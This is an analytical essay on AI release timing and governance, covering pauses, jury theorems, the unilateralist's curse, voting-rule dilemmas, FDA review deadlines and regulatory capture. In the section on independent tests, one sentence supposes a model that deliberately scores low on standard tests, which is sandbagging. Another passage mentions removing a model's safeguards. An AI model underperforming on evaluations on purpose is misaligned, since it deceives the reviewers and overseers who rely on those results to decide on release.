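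Tests can improve on a fixed date. Bostrom adds a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Repeating it still separates terrible systems from tolerable ones. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 1.5 years to 3 in another, and expected well-being rises in both. This is another example of option value, and Bostrom attaches the same condition, that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

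### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and some of them concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and none follows, even though nobody paused, later warnings lose credibility.

A pause can also move the work elsewhere. Developers in less cooperative countries may carry on, or a national-security exemption may shift research from civilian companies to the armed forces, which are more secretive and more interested in weapons. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, companies may be able to advance suddenly, and society will have had no experience with the intermediate models.

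Other pauses might never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to someone who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they may prefer a later one. Even if everyone is rational, the people in power may always be young and healthy enough to wait.

The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a company that uses its lead to take extra precautions does relatively little harm, because the pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to become bureaucratic and outlast its purpose. A worldwide ban could keep developers from moving to countries without one, but it would need an enforcement system that might itself become oppressive. He is also open to a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest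 data centres are idle.

None of these harms comes with a probability, so the list can't show that pauses usually backfire. Designing the pause differently could also fix many of the problems, for example by leaving out the military exemption or setting an end date. The type of pause Bostrom finds most attractive has a different weakness, which is that leads are short. He puts them at a few months, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

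### Whether to learn first

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether safety research should come before or after the race to a more capable system. It models a laboratory progressing from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Risk accumulates with every month an AI runs and with every step to a stronger one. A regulator promises that the monthly risk will stay under a ceiling and that, to prevent a rival from overtaking, no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. It must make both promises without knowing how much protection safety research provides.

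Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgments. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 months, while the schedule allows 30. If research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

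Under his own plan, the laboratory first spends a year doing only safety research on its existing model, then follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan fulfils both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

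Gan also compares 12-month pauses that begin at different points. If early discoveries fully protect later models, starting at once is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting at once remains best even if research becomes three times as productive along the way. A substantially later start is better only if half of the early knowledge becomes useless as well. The best time to start is then about month nine, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at once. But a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the monthly ceiling.

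This contradicts Bostrom less than it seems, because Gan's timeline starts when a laboratory already has an AI that can do its programmers' work. Both would have researchers study a powerful system before going further, but they differ on how much researchers can learn from it about a stronger one. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. If it removes none, then in his model slowing down does harm, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous systems. A rule that limits research on new capabilities to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

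### Seven-week leads and laws for 2028

Waits of a year or more are long compared with the time a model stays ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of performance, for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' progress on the index has also sped up, from about eight points a year before April 2024 to about 15 a year afterwards. The American government shortened its voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but even 30 days would take up more than half of a seven-week lead.

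Laws take effect much more slowly. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report by the research institute BISI. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on the same day, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has scheduled audits from 2028. At the recent rate, the lead on Epoch AI's index would change hands about seven times during 2027.

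This comparison makes the laws look slower than they are. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last, and a law that covers all frontier models doesn't need rewriting for each one. A legislature can also set the rules before a dangerous model exists, which no review of a finished model can do. The postponed duties are a clearer case of Collingridge's problem. Officials gain 16 months to learn how the first group of systems behaves. But an employer that bought hiring software in the summer of 2026 will have relied on it for more than a year by December 2027, and will have a reason to ask for another postponement.

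## How voting rules and vetoes turn individual errors into group errors

In the calculations so far, one person weighs the risk and chooses the date. In practice, a board votes, several agencies each have to approve, or five companies with similar models decide separately. The same five opinions can lead to release under one rule for combining them and refusal under another.

### Eleven judges

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose eleven judges vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, and each is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven. Adding this up for k from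 6 to 11 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 92%. With three such judges it would be 78%, and the majority of a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

The theorem works in reverse when each judge is right less than half the time. Enlarging the group then makes the majority less reliable, as Grofman, Owen and Feld set out in *13 theorems in search of truth*. Eleven judges who are each right 40% of the time reach the correct majority verdict only 25% of the time. The theorem also assumes that one of the two options is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls its main metaphysical assumption. Later theorems change the premises, and some conclude that a fairly small group is best or that even a huge one remains fallible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

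### Eleven readers of one report

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when a panel reviews an AI model, because the members often work from the same test report, which the developer often wrote. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses this problem for courts. If the wind has blown an innocent man's hair to a crime scene, every juror sees the same hair, and a large jury will be misled just as a small one would be.

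Suppose the developer's report points to the right decision 75% of the time, and each of eleven reviewers independently interprets it correctly 90% of the time. One reviewer alone is right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, like Condorcet's judges. (The second term covers reviewers who misread a misleading report and are right by accident.) A majority of the eleven will almost always read the report correctly, so the panel is right about as often as the report is, 75% of the time, compared with 92% for eleven of Condorcet's judges. A panel of a thousand would do no better. If every reviewer read the report perfectly, one reviewer would do as well as eleven.

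Agreement among such reviewers is also weak evidence. Suppose the odds that the model is safe are even before anyone votes. If eleven independent judges all call it safe, the odds rise to about 11,000 to 1, but they rise only to 3 to 1 if all eleven are readers of the same report. Dietrich and List conclude that a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even by a unanimous vote. An official who wanted to be 95% sure before approving a release could never become that sure by adding more readers of the same report.

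Adding tests would help more than adding reviewers. If three laboratories ran separate tests, each giving the correct result 75% of the time, someone who read all three reports correctly and followed the majority would be right 84% of the time. The laboratories would need to use different methods, because a model that deliberately scores low on one standard test might do so at all three laboratories.

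Some kinds of dependence do less damage. Dietrich and List note that in earlier models, where some jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought, a large group still becomes almost infallible if the votes aren't too closely correlated. In those models, each juror still has some independent access to the facts.

### When the experts are wrong together

Experts can make the same mistake without reading the same report. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict the best score any model would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The median voter's side wins a majority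 vote, so the panel would have voted no if asked whether any model would reach 30% by the end of 2026.

The institute cautions that the set of problems changes, so later scores may be lower. One reader of its post noted that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that the four leading models had together already solved three. One missed forecast would be weak evidence on its own, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports errors in the same direction on three other AI tests in an earlier tournament. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress even more than the specialists.

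A survey in April and May 2026 had a similar result. It asked how long a programming task a model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

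In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Adding superforecasters to a panel of experts would therefore not have cancelled the experts' error. Adding company heads might have, but they have a strong interest in release.

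These forecasters were all predicting models that didn't exist yet, whereas a panel reviewing a finished model can look at its scores. So the shared error matters more for rules written in advance, such as which models need a review and how long the review should last.

### One optimist among five

Independent errors can cancel under majority voting, but not when any one member of a group can act alone. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but almost none had. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

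Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of a general problem. Suppose several people can each take some action, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the action's value with some error. The person with the most favourable estimate will be the one who acts, and that estimate is likely to be too high. The action therefore happens too often, even though nobody is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

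Their model has N actors and an action whose true value is V. Each actor estimates the value as V + d, where d is a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is below x. If V is negative, one actor wrongly thinks the action worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of the N does so is

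P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If releasing a model has a true value of −1 and actors' errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor would wrongly release it 16% of the time, because F(1) is about 0.84. The probability that at least one actor releases it is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The risk rises even though each actor's judgment is as good as before, because the most optimistic actor in a group of five overestimates the value by about 1.16 on average.

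The table gives the probability of a wrong decision for five such actors under different rules.

| True value of release | Possible error | Any one may release | Majority decides | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Wrongful release | 11% | 0.01% | Almost never |
| −1 | Wrongful release | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| −0.5 | Wrongful release | 84% | 17% | 0.3% |
| +0.5 | Wrongful withholding | 0.3% | 17% | 84% |
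| +1 | Wrongful withholding | 0.01% | 3% | 58% |
| +2 | Wrongful withholding | Almost never | 0.01% | 11% |

If anyone may release a model, a slightly harmful one is nearly always released, but the expected damage is greatest for models with a value of about −1.

The left-hand column describes five developers with comparable models, where releasing any one model would give the public the same ability, or five people who each have a copy of the same weights. It doesn't apply to a company that alone holds the weights of its model.

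The right-hand column describes veto holders, and its errors mirror those of the left. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The underworld would have returned him if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some of these vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest and mistaken view of the common good. A model worth +1 has a 16% chance of being wrongly withheld with one veto holder and an 82% chance with ten. The Commerce Department in effect stopped two of Anthropic's releases in June 2026. A government that gives another agency the power to stop releases should expect to lose more good models, even if the new agency's judgment is excellent.

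Extra caution is still worthwhile if wrongful release is much the worse error. Suppose models worth −1 and +1 are equally common. Requiring four votes out of five to release a model, instead of three, cuts wrongful releases from 3% to 0.3% but raises wrongful withholding from 3% to 18%. That is an improvement if a wrongful release does more than about five times as much damage as a wrongful withholding. Requiring all five votes is a further improvement only if it does more than about 150 times as much damage. Even the stricter of the two regulators described earlier, who thought a disaster 99 times as bad as a success would be good, should therefore prefer four votes to unanimity if the panel's votes are this informative.

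These figures all assume that the actors' errors are independent. If half the variance of each actor's error comes from a common source, such as a misleading test, the chance of wrongly releasing the −1 model becomes about 41% if anyone may act, 11% by majority and 1.5% by unanimity. If the whole error is common to all five, the chance is 16% under every rule, because all five make the same judgment. A good voting rule therefore does little for a panel that has only the developer's report to go on.

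### What a well-meaning actor should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Actors in this position should become less willing to act or block others on their own, enough that the group as a whole would no longer be expected to act too often or too seldom. The principle applies equally to veto holders and would-be releasers, and the paper describes several ways to follow it.

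The simplest remedy is deliberation. If five actors share everything they know and act on the average of their estimates, the chance of wrongly releasing the −1 model falls to about 1.3%, which is better than a majority vote. But deliberation takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous. A laboratory that has found a way to remove a model's safeguards can't consult widely about whether to publish the method. People who have heard all the same arguments may also still disagree. Deliberation can also make members' judgments less independent, if they adopt the first speaker's view instead of contributing their own.

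An actor can also correct for her own optimism without talking to anyone. Before acting, she assumes that everyone else has decided against it, because her decision only matters in that case, and estimates what the action would then be worth. Sensible auction bidders do the same when they bid less than they think the item is worth. If true values are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

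For four actors, the higher threshold reduces the chance of wrongly releasing the −1 model from 50% to about 9%, but raises the chance of wrongly withholding the +1 model from almost nothing to about 6%. An executive who estimated the value of a release at 0.8 would have to withhold the model even though she believed, on her own evidence, that releasing it would do good. She would also need to know roughly how many others were in her position and whether they were using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people can seldom do such calculations and that real benefits and harms are rarely easy to quantify.

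Their remaining proposal is less demanding because actors may keep their own opinions as long as they defer to the group in what they do. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of the five may decide, the group errs as often as one person does, 16% of the time instead of 58%. More realistically, actors can obey existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, imagine how one would go and act accordingly.

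Deferring to national law does not help if countries decide separately, because the release then depends on the most optimistic government. Strict rules within each country can offset this. Suppose five countries each have a developer with such a model, and each requires approval from three independent reviewers. At least one country would wrongly approve a −1 model about 2% of the time, and all five would refuse a +1 model about 1% of the time. But if one of the five left the decision to a single reviewer, the chance of a wrongful release would rise to about 17%.

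A vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. Those able to release a model are easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that they are a skewed sample, since anyone who thought the technology was a bad idea may never have acquired the means. This is a serious problem for AI, because a poll of the companies that build frontier models leaves out everyone who declined to build one. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, and taking it away from any actor who intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they don't settle either question.

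### Whether conformity would have silenced Ellsberg

Few critics dispute the mathematics. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, calls the argument true and asks where it matters in practice. He argues that societies have long dealt with people who act on too much optimism, and that many institutions make good use of them. A researcher who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug testing are designed to catch the dangerous ones. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their own prospects, but the market still benefits from their attempts.

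He thinks the curse deserves attention where no such protection exists, as with small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he said that future AI, but not the AI of the time, would combine all three. By his reasoning, the form of release matters a great deal. A hosted model released in stages resembles the molecule because the developer can catch a mistake at the next stage, which isn't possible once the weights are open.

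A more hostile essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the principle would have stopped some of the best things that individuals have done. It cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It says people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish for promotion. It adds that where caution is necessary, as with weapons, people know the dangers and should argue from them directly.

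Bostrom and colleagues had raised this objection to their own argument, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who did harm. They add that a wider imaginary electorate, including the American public, might have voted for the leak.

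This second reply makes the principle rather easy to stretch. An employee who wants to publish a company's model can also imagine that people who understood what it could do would vote to release it, and there is no way to check his guess.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's main answer is that the curse may be real and still have done good, by counteracting an even stronger habit of deference. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) adds that past dissenters may simply have been lucky. Many of them were in effect making the same bet, on the benefits of science, and it succeeded. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, and the conformity persists, removing the curse alone would make things worse.

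Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation fits AI companies. The final paper suggests that modern science rewards originality so much that scientists have little bias left against acting alone. The same is plausible for a technology company that wants to be first, but less plausible for an official whose career depends on avoiding blame.

The assumption of shared values is easier to challenge. In the discussion of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reader objected that Galileo and the Church wanted different things, and that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. When people have different values, the one who acts may not have misjudged anything. The two regulators who put the same 5% risk on a release but voted differently had made no error that a vote could cancel, and there was no true value of V that both would accept. A majority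 vote then measures what most members want, which may be a good reason to follow it, but Condorcet's theorem no longer supports doing so. Companies that compete for customers fit the model even less well, because it assumes well-meaning actors.

Conformity can also help a group whose cooperation harms everyone else. The 2013 draft describes mafia bosses who could each destroy their cartel by leaving it, and notes that everyone else is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. A rule that frontier developers should defer to one another would restrain a reckless developer, but also an honest one that wanted to reveal what the others were hiding.

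### Two majorities for release and one against

Even a panel with good evidence and shared values can reach a verdict that contradicts its own findings. Suppose three reviewers examine a model, and the law allows its release only if its capability is tolerable and its safeguards hold.

| Reviewer | Capability is tolerable | Safeguards hold | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
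| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, yet the majority finds both conditions met and still refuses the release. Legal scholars described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named its general form the discursive dilemma. The developer will ask what it has to fix, but the panel has found no unmet condition. If the panel releases the model instead, it does so against the votes of two of its three members.

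A panel of three reviewers can take a majority vote on each of two conditions and release the model if both pass, or it can vote only on the release. The error rates differ. Suppose each reviewer is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently. When a model meets both conditions, a reviewer will recognise this only 49% of the time. The panel will release such a model 61% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 49% of the time if it votes on the release. If the safeguards fail but the other condition is met, the panel will wrongly release the model 17% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 11% of the time if it votes on the release.

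The gap widens with eleven reviewers. Voting on the conditions releases a sound model 85% of the time, but voting on the release does so only 47% of the time, slightly less often than with three. Each reviewer supports the sound model a little less than half the time, so by Condorcet's theorem adding reviewers makes a majority for release less likely. Wrongful release of a model with failing safeguards falls to 7% when reviewers vote on the conditions and 1.5% when they vote on the release. If the two kinds of model are equally common, voting on the release is better only if wrongful release is more than about six and a half times as harmful as wrongful withholding.

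A chair who knows how Ana, Boris and Clara see the evidence can get either result by choosing what to put to the vote. The panel should therefore settle the procedure before its members see the test results.

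## When intervention by governments and other institutions helps or harms the decision

Even with the best voting rule, a panel's decision has no effect if the developer ignores it, so somebody has to be able to persuade or overrule the developer. An intervention is any act by a government or other institution that changes a release decision, whether it delays the release, narrows it, forbids it or brings it forward. It improves the decision only if the people who intervene know more than the developer or have better reasons for their choice.

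### What a developer leaves out

For the regulator with the 10% threshold, B = 1 and L = 9. Suppose customers enjoy half the benefit, leaving 0.5 for the developer, and the whole company is worth 1. The developer can't lose more than 1, because bankruptcy wipes out any claim beyond its assets. Its threshold is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 33%. A selfish developer that estimated risks perfectly would still release a model with a 20% chance of disaster, since other people would bear most of the loss. Economists call the loss that falls on other people an externality.

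A law that makes developers compensate victims brings developers' interests closer to society's, but only up to what the company and its insurers can pay. Developers can also be too reluctant to release a model. A developer that would earn little from a model for rare diseases, and fears lawsuits, may withhold it even though patients would gain from its release. A government could then improve the decision by paying for the release or limiting the developer's liability.

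Governments may also know things that no test of a model can show, for example that a criminal gang already has a way into the hospital networks the model could attack. Suppose the developer's test has raised the odds that a release is safe to 3 to 1. If an independent intelligence source that is right 90% of the time then indicates danger, the odds fall to 1 to 3. Secret information can favour release too, if officials know that the hospitals have blocked the gang's way in without announcing it.

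Only a public body can bind developers that haven't agreed to any restrictions. If five companies have comparable models, a voluntary pact doesn't restrain a company that doesn't sign it. A law can replace their five separate release decisions with one, at least within one country.

### Harm that people see and benefits that they don't

Suppose an official deciding on the same release fears blame, and so gives visible harm ten times the weight of an equal amount of lost benefit. With B = 1 and L = 9, her threshold is 1/(1 + 90), or about 1.1%. Putting her in charge corrects the developer's error when the risk is between 10% and 33%. When the risk is between 1.1% and 10%, she blocks a release that the developer would have been right to make.

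The longest argument over this bias concerns medicines. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to get Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for their claims that a new drug works. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the benefits they lost because useful ones never appeared. He found the loss much greater, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases. According to the economics website Econlib, he counted an average of 43 effective new drugs introduced each year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after. Critics of the FDA called the resulting delay in new drugs the "drug lag".

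If Peltzman was right, patients can lose a great deal without noticing. His figures are weaker evidence that officials were too cautious, because he blamed the cost of complying with the law, which companies would have to pay even if officials were not cautious at all. Comparing the number of drugs before and after 1962 also can't rule out that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. A 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute found no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approved or rejected drugs too readily, partly because the answer depends on values that people may not share.

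Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which supports Peltzman, though the case for speed is unusually strong in a pandemic. But *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) suggests that regulators may lean towards approval. The number of drugs an agency approves is public at once, while side effects can take years to emerge, and both companies and patient groups usually campaign for approval. An official's bias therefore depends on which of her errors other people notice. A reviewer of AI models would probably approve too many releases if her minister boasts about how many the agency has cleared, and too few if the minister fears a hacking scandal.

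### Approvals in the last two months

Governments usually speed up a slow regulator by setting deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In exchange, the agency agreed to decide nine out of ten applications within six months for urgent drugs and twelve months (ten after 1997) for the rest. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The FDA was not legally required to meet the deadlines, but it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed them.

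In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether the haste did harm. They compared safety problems that emerged after approval in drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline and in drugs it had approved at other times. The most serious of these problems were withdrawal on safety grounds and a new black-box warning, the strongest warning a label can carry. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had worse safety records.

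The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them but replied that the agency's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*, show severe safety problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). At the 5% rate, four or five of the drugs approved near a deadline would have had such problems. The finding therefore depends on about nine additional drugs, and a few wrong records could change it noticeably.

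A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), answered some of the doubts. It first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of officials' decisions. Once the six-month limit applied, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four, and the rate fell twelvefold by month eight. For ordinary drugs, the surge came in month twelve, then shifted to month ten when the deadline moved there. It is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would explain this pattern.

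The link to safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal. The comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which should have been among the hardest cases. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because reviewers take longest over the riskiest drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that reviewers cut short the final stage, when they settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks.

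Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Schick and colleagues (2017) studied more than 200 drugs and found that how close approval came to the deadline did not predict warnings or withdrawals, according to the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. Only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn and 30 received warnings, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had some kind of safety problem, and that problems were more common in drugs approved near a deadline. Yet drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. So a quick review isn't dangerous in itself, perhaps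 because reviewers finish the easy cases first.

Cohen and his co-authors found the same pattern where no formal deadline exists. In the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for any other month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved just before these dates had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs were no more novel than others, and their makers had not timed their applications to win approval then. Cohen and his co-authors estimate that the rushed approvals lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They add that, although nobody would choose to relax the standard only in December, rushed approvals could still do good overall if regulators are otherwise too strict.

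On balance, deadlines change when officials decide and probably make some last-minute decisions worse. This matters for the American government's pre-release review of AI models, which can take up to 30 days and needs a default outcome if the reviewer hasn't decided by then. If the default is release, a reviewer with unresolved doubts must either refuse before she can justify it or allow a release she doesn't trust. If the default is withholding, she can avoid blame by doing nothing. Allowing her one extension, for which she must publish a reason, would give her a better option. Cohen and his co-authors also propose holding some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review before the final go-ahead. With staged release of an AI model, the reviewer could similarly re-examine a last-minute approval while only a few partners had the model.

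### When the industry writes the rules

George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Each firm in an industry gains a lot from a rule that favours it, while each customer loses a little, so the firms organise and the customers don't. Regulation then tends to serve the industry it was supposed to restrain. One of his examples was the board that licensed American airlines, which had not let in any new major carrier since it was created in 1938.

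A safety rule can unintentionally have the same effect. If every model needs a test that costs $5 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05% of its revenue, while one with revenue of $10 million pays half. The rule may still be worth having, but the large developer has a reason to support it that is unrelated to safety.

The American framework for reviewing frontier models shows how such an advantage could arise. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September 2026 to publish the framework. Officials had finished it on 1 August and previewed it with selected technology companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. This doesn't prove capture, because the companies at the preview may have changed nothing and may build most of the models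 that the framework covers. But those companies can prepare for rules that their competitors haven't read, and outsiders can't check whether the rules favour them.

Regulators cannot avoid some contact with industry, since they need its data and often its money. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of fees from drug companies. Interest groups do not always benefit from the rules they ask for. Drug companies and patient groups had wanted faster reviews, but Carpenter and colleagues think these may have hurt both groups when approved drugs later proved unsafe.

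### Reviewers with an interest in the answer

A government that reviews a model may also want to buy it, use it against foreign computers, or protect a project of its own. An agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits as long as it has a skilled hacking model and the defenders of those networks do not. Its advice to delay the release might still be right, but it is weaker evidence for delay than the same advice from an agency with nothing to gain.

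In the 1970s the American government adopted a standard cipher for protecting civilian data, after a review by the National Security Agency, which also breaks codes. The cipher resisted a method of attack that the agency already knew about but academic researchers didn't publish until around 1990. It also had a shorter key than IBM's original design, which made it easier for anyone with enough computing power to break by trying every key. The agency's secret knowledge and its codebreaking work were both reasons to pay attention to its advice, and outsiders at the time couldn't tell which one explained a given change.

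Officials may also apply pressure without issuing an order. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing titles it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to ban books, but its notices mentioned prosecution, and a policeman visited to ask what the distributor had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled the practice unconstitutional. The publishers could prove what had happened because the commission had put its requests in writing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court ruled that people who blamed officials for social media companies' removal of their posts could not sue, because they could not show that the officials' pressure had caused their harm. An AI developer that hopes for government contracts may prefer not to complain.

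Several agencies with overlapping powers can each act properly and still leave a developer with no lawful option. In March 2023 New York's attorney general told a court that the cryptocurrency ether was a security, and within three weeks the federal commodities regulator told another court that it was a commodity. Similarly, one agency might require an AI developer to keep every user's requests so that investigators can trace an attack, and another might require it to delete them for privacy. Overlapping powers can also cause delay. If three agencies review a model one after another and each takes 30 days, the reviews take 90 days, nearly twice the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead of its competitors.

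### Investors, boards and election money

Private institutions intervene too. An investor can make the next round of funding depend on a launch date. An investor with all its money in a single developer has much the same incentives as that developer. A pension fund that owns shares in hospitals, banks and power companies would bear more of the loss from a disaster, so it has more reason to ask for caution.

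A board with the legal authority to overrule management may still be unable to make its decision last. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used that authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and gave almost no reason beyond saying he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The directors had given staff and investors little reason to accept the decision.

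Companies also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025, supports candidates who want one national set of AI rules rather than what it calls a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival network, wants stricter oversight. Its committee Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

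| Network | Spending on the 2026 elections | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |
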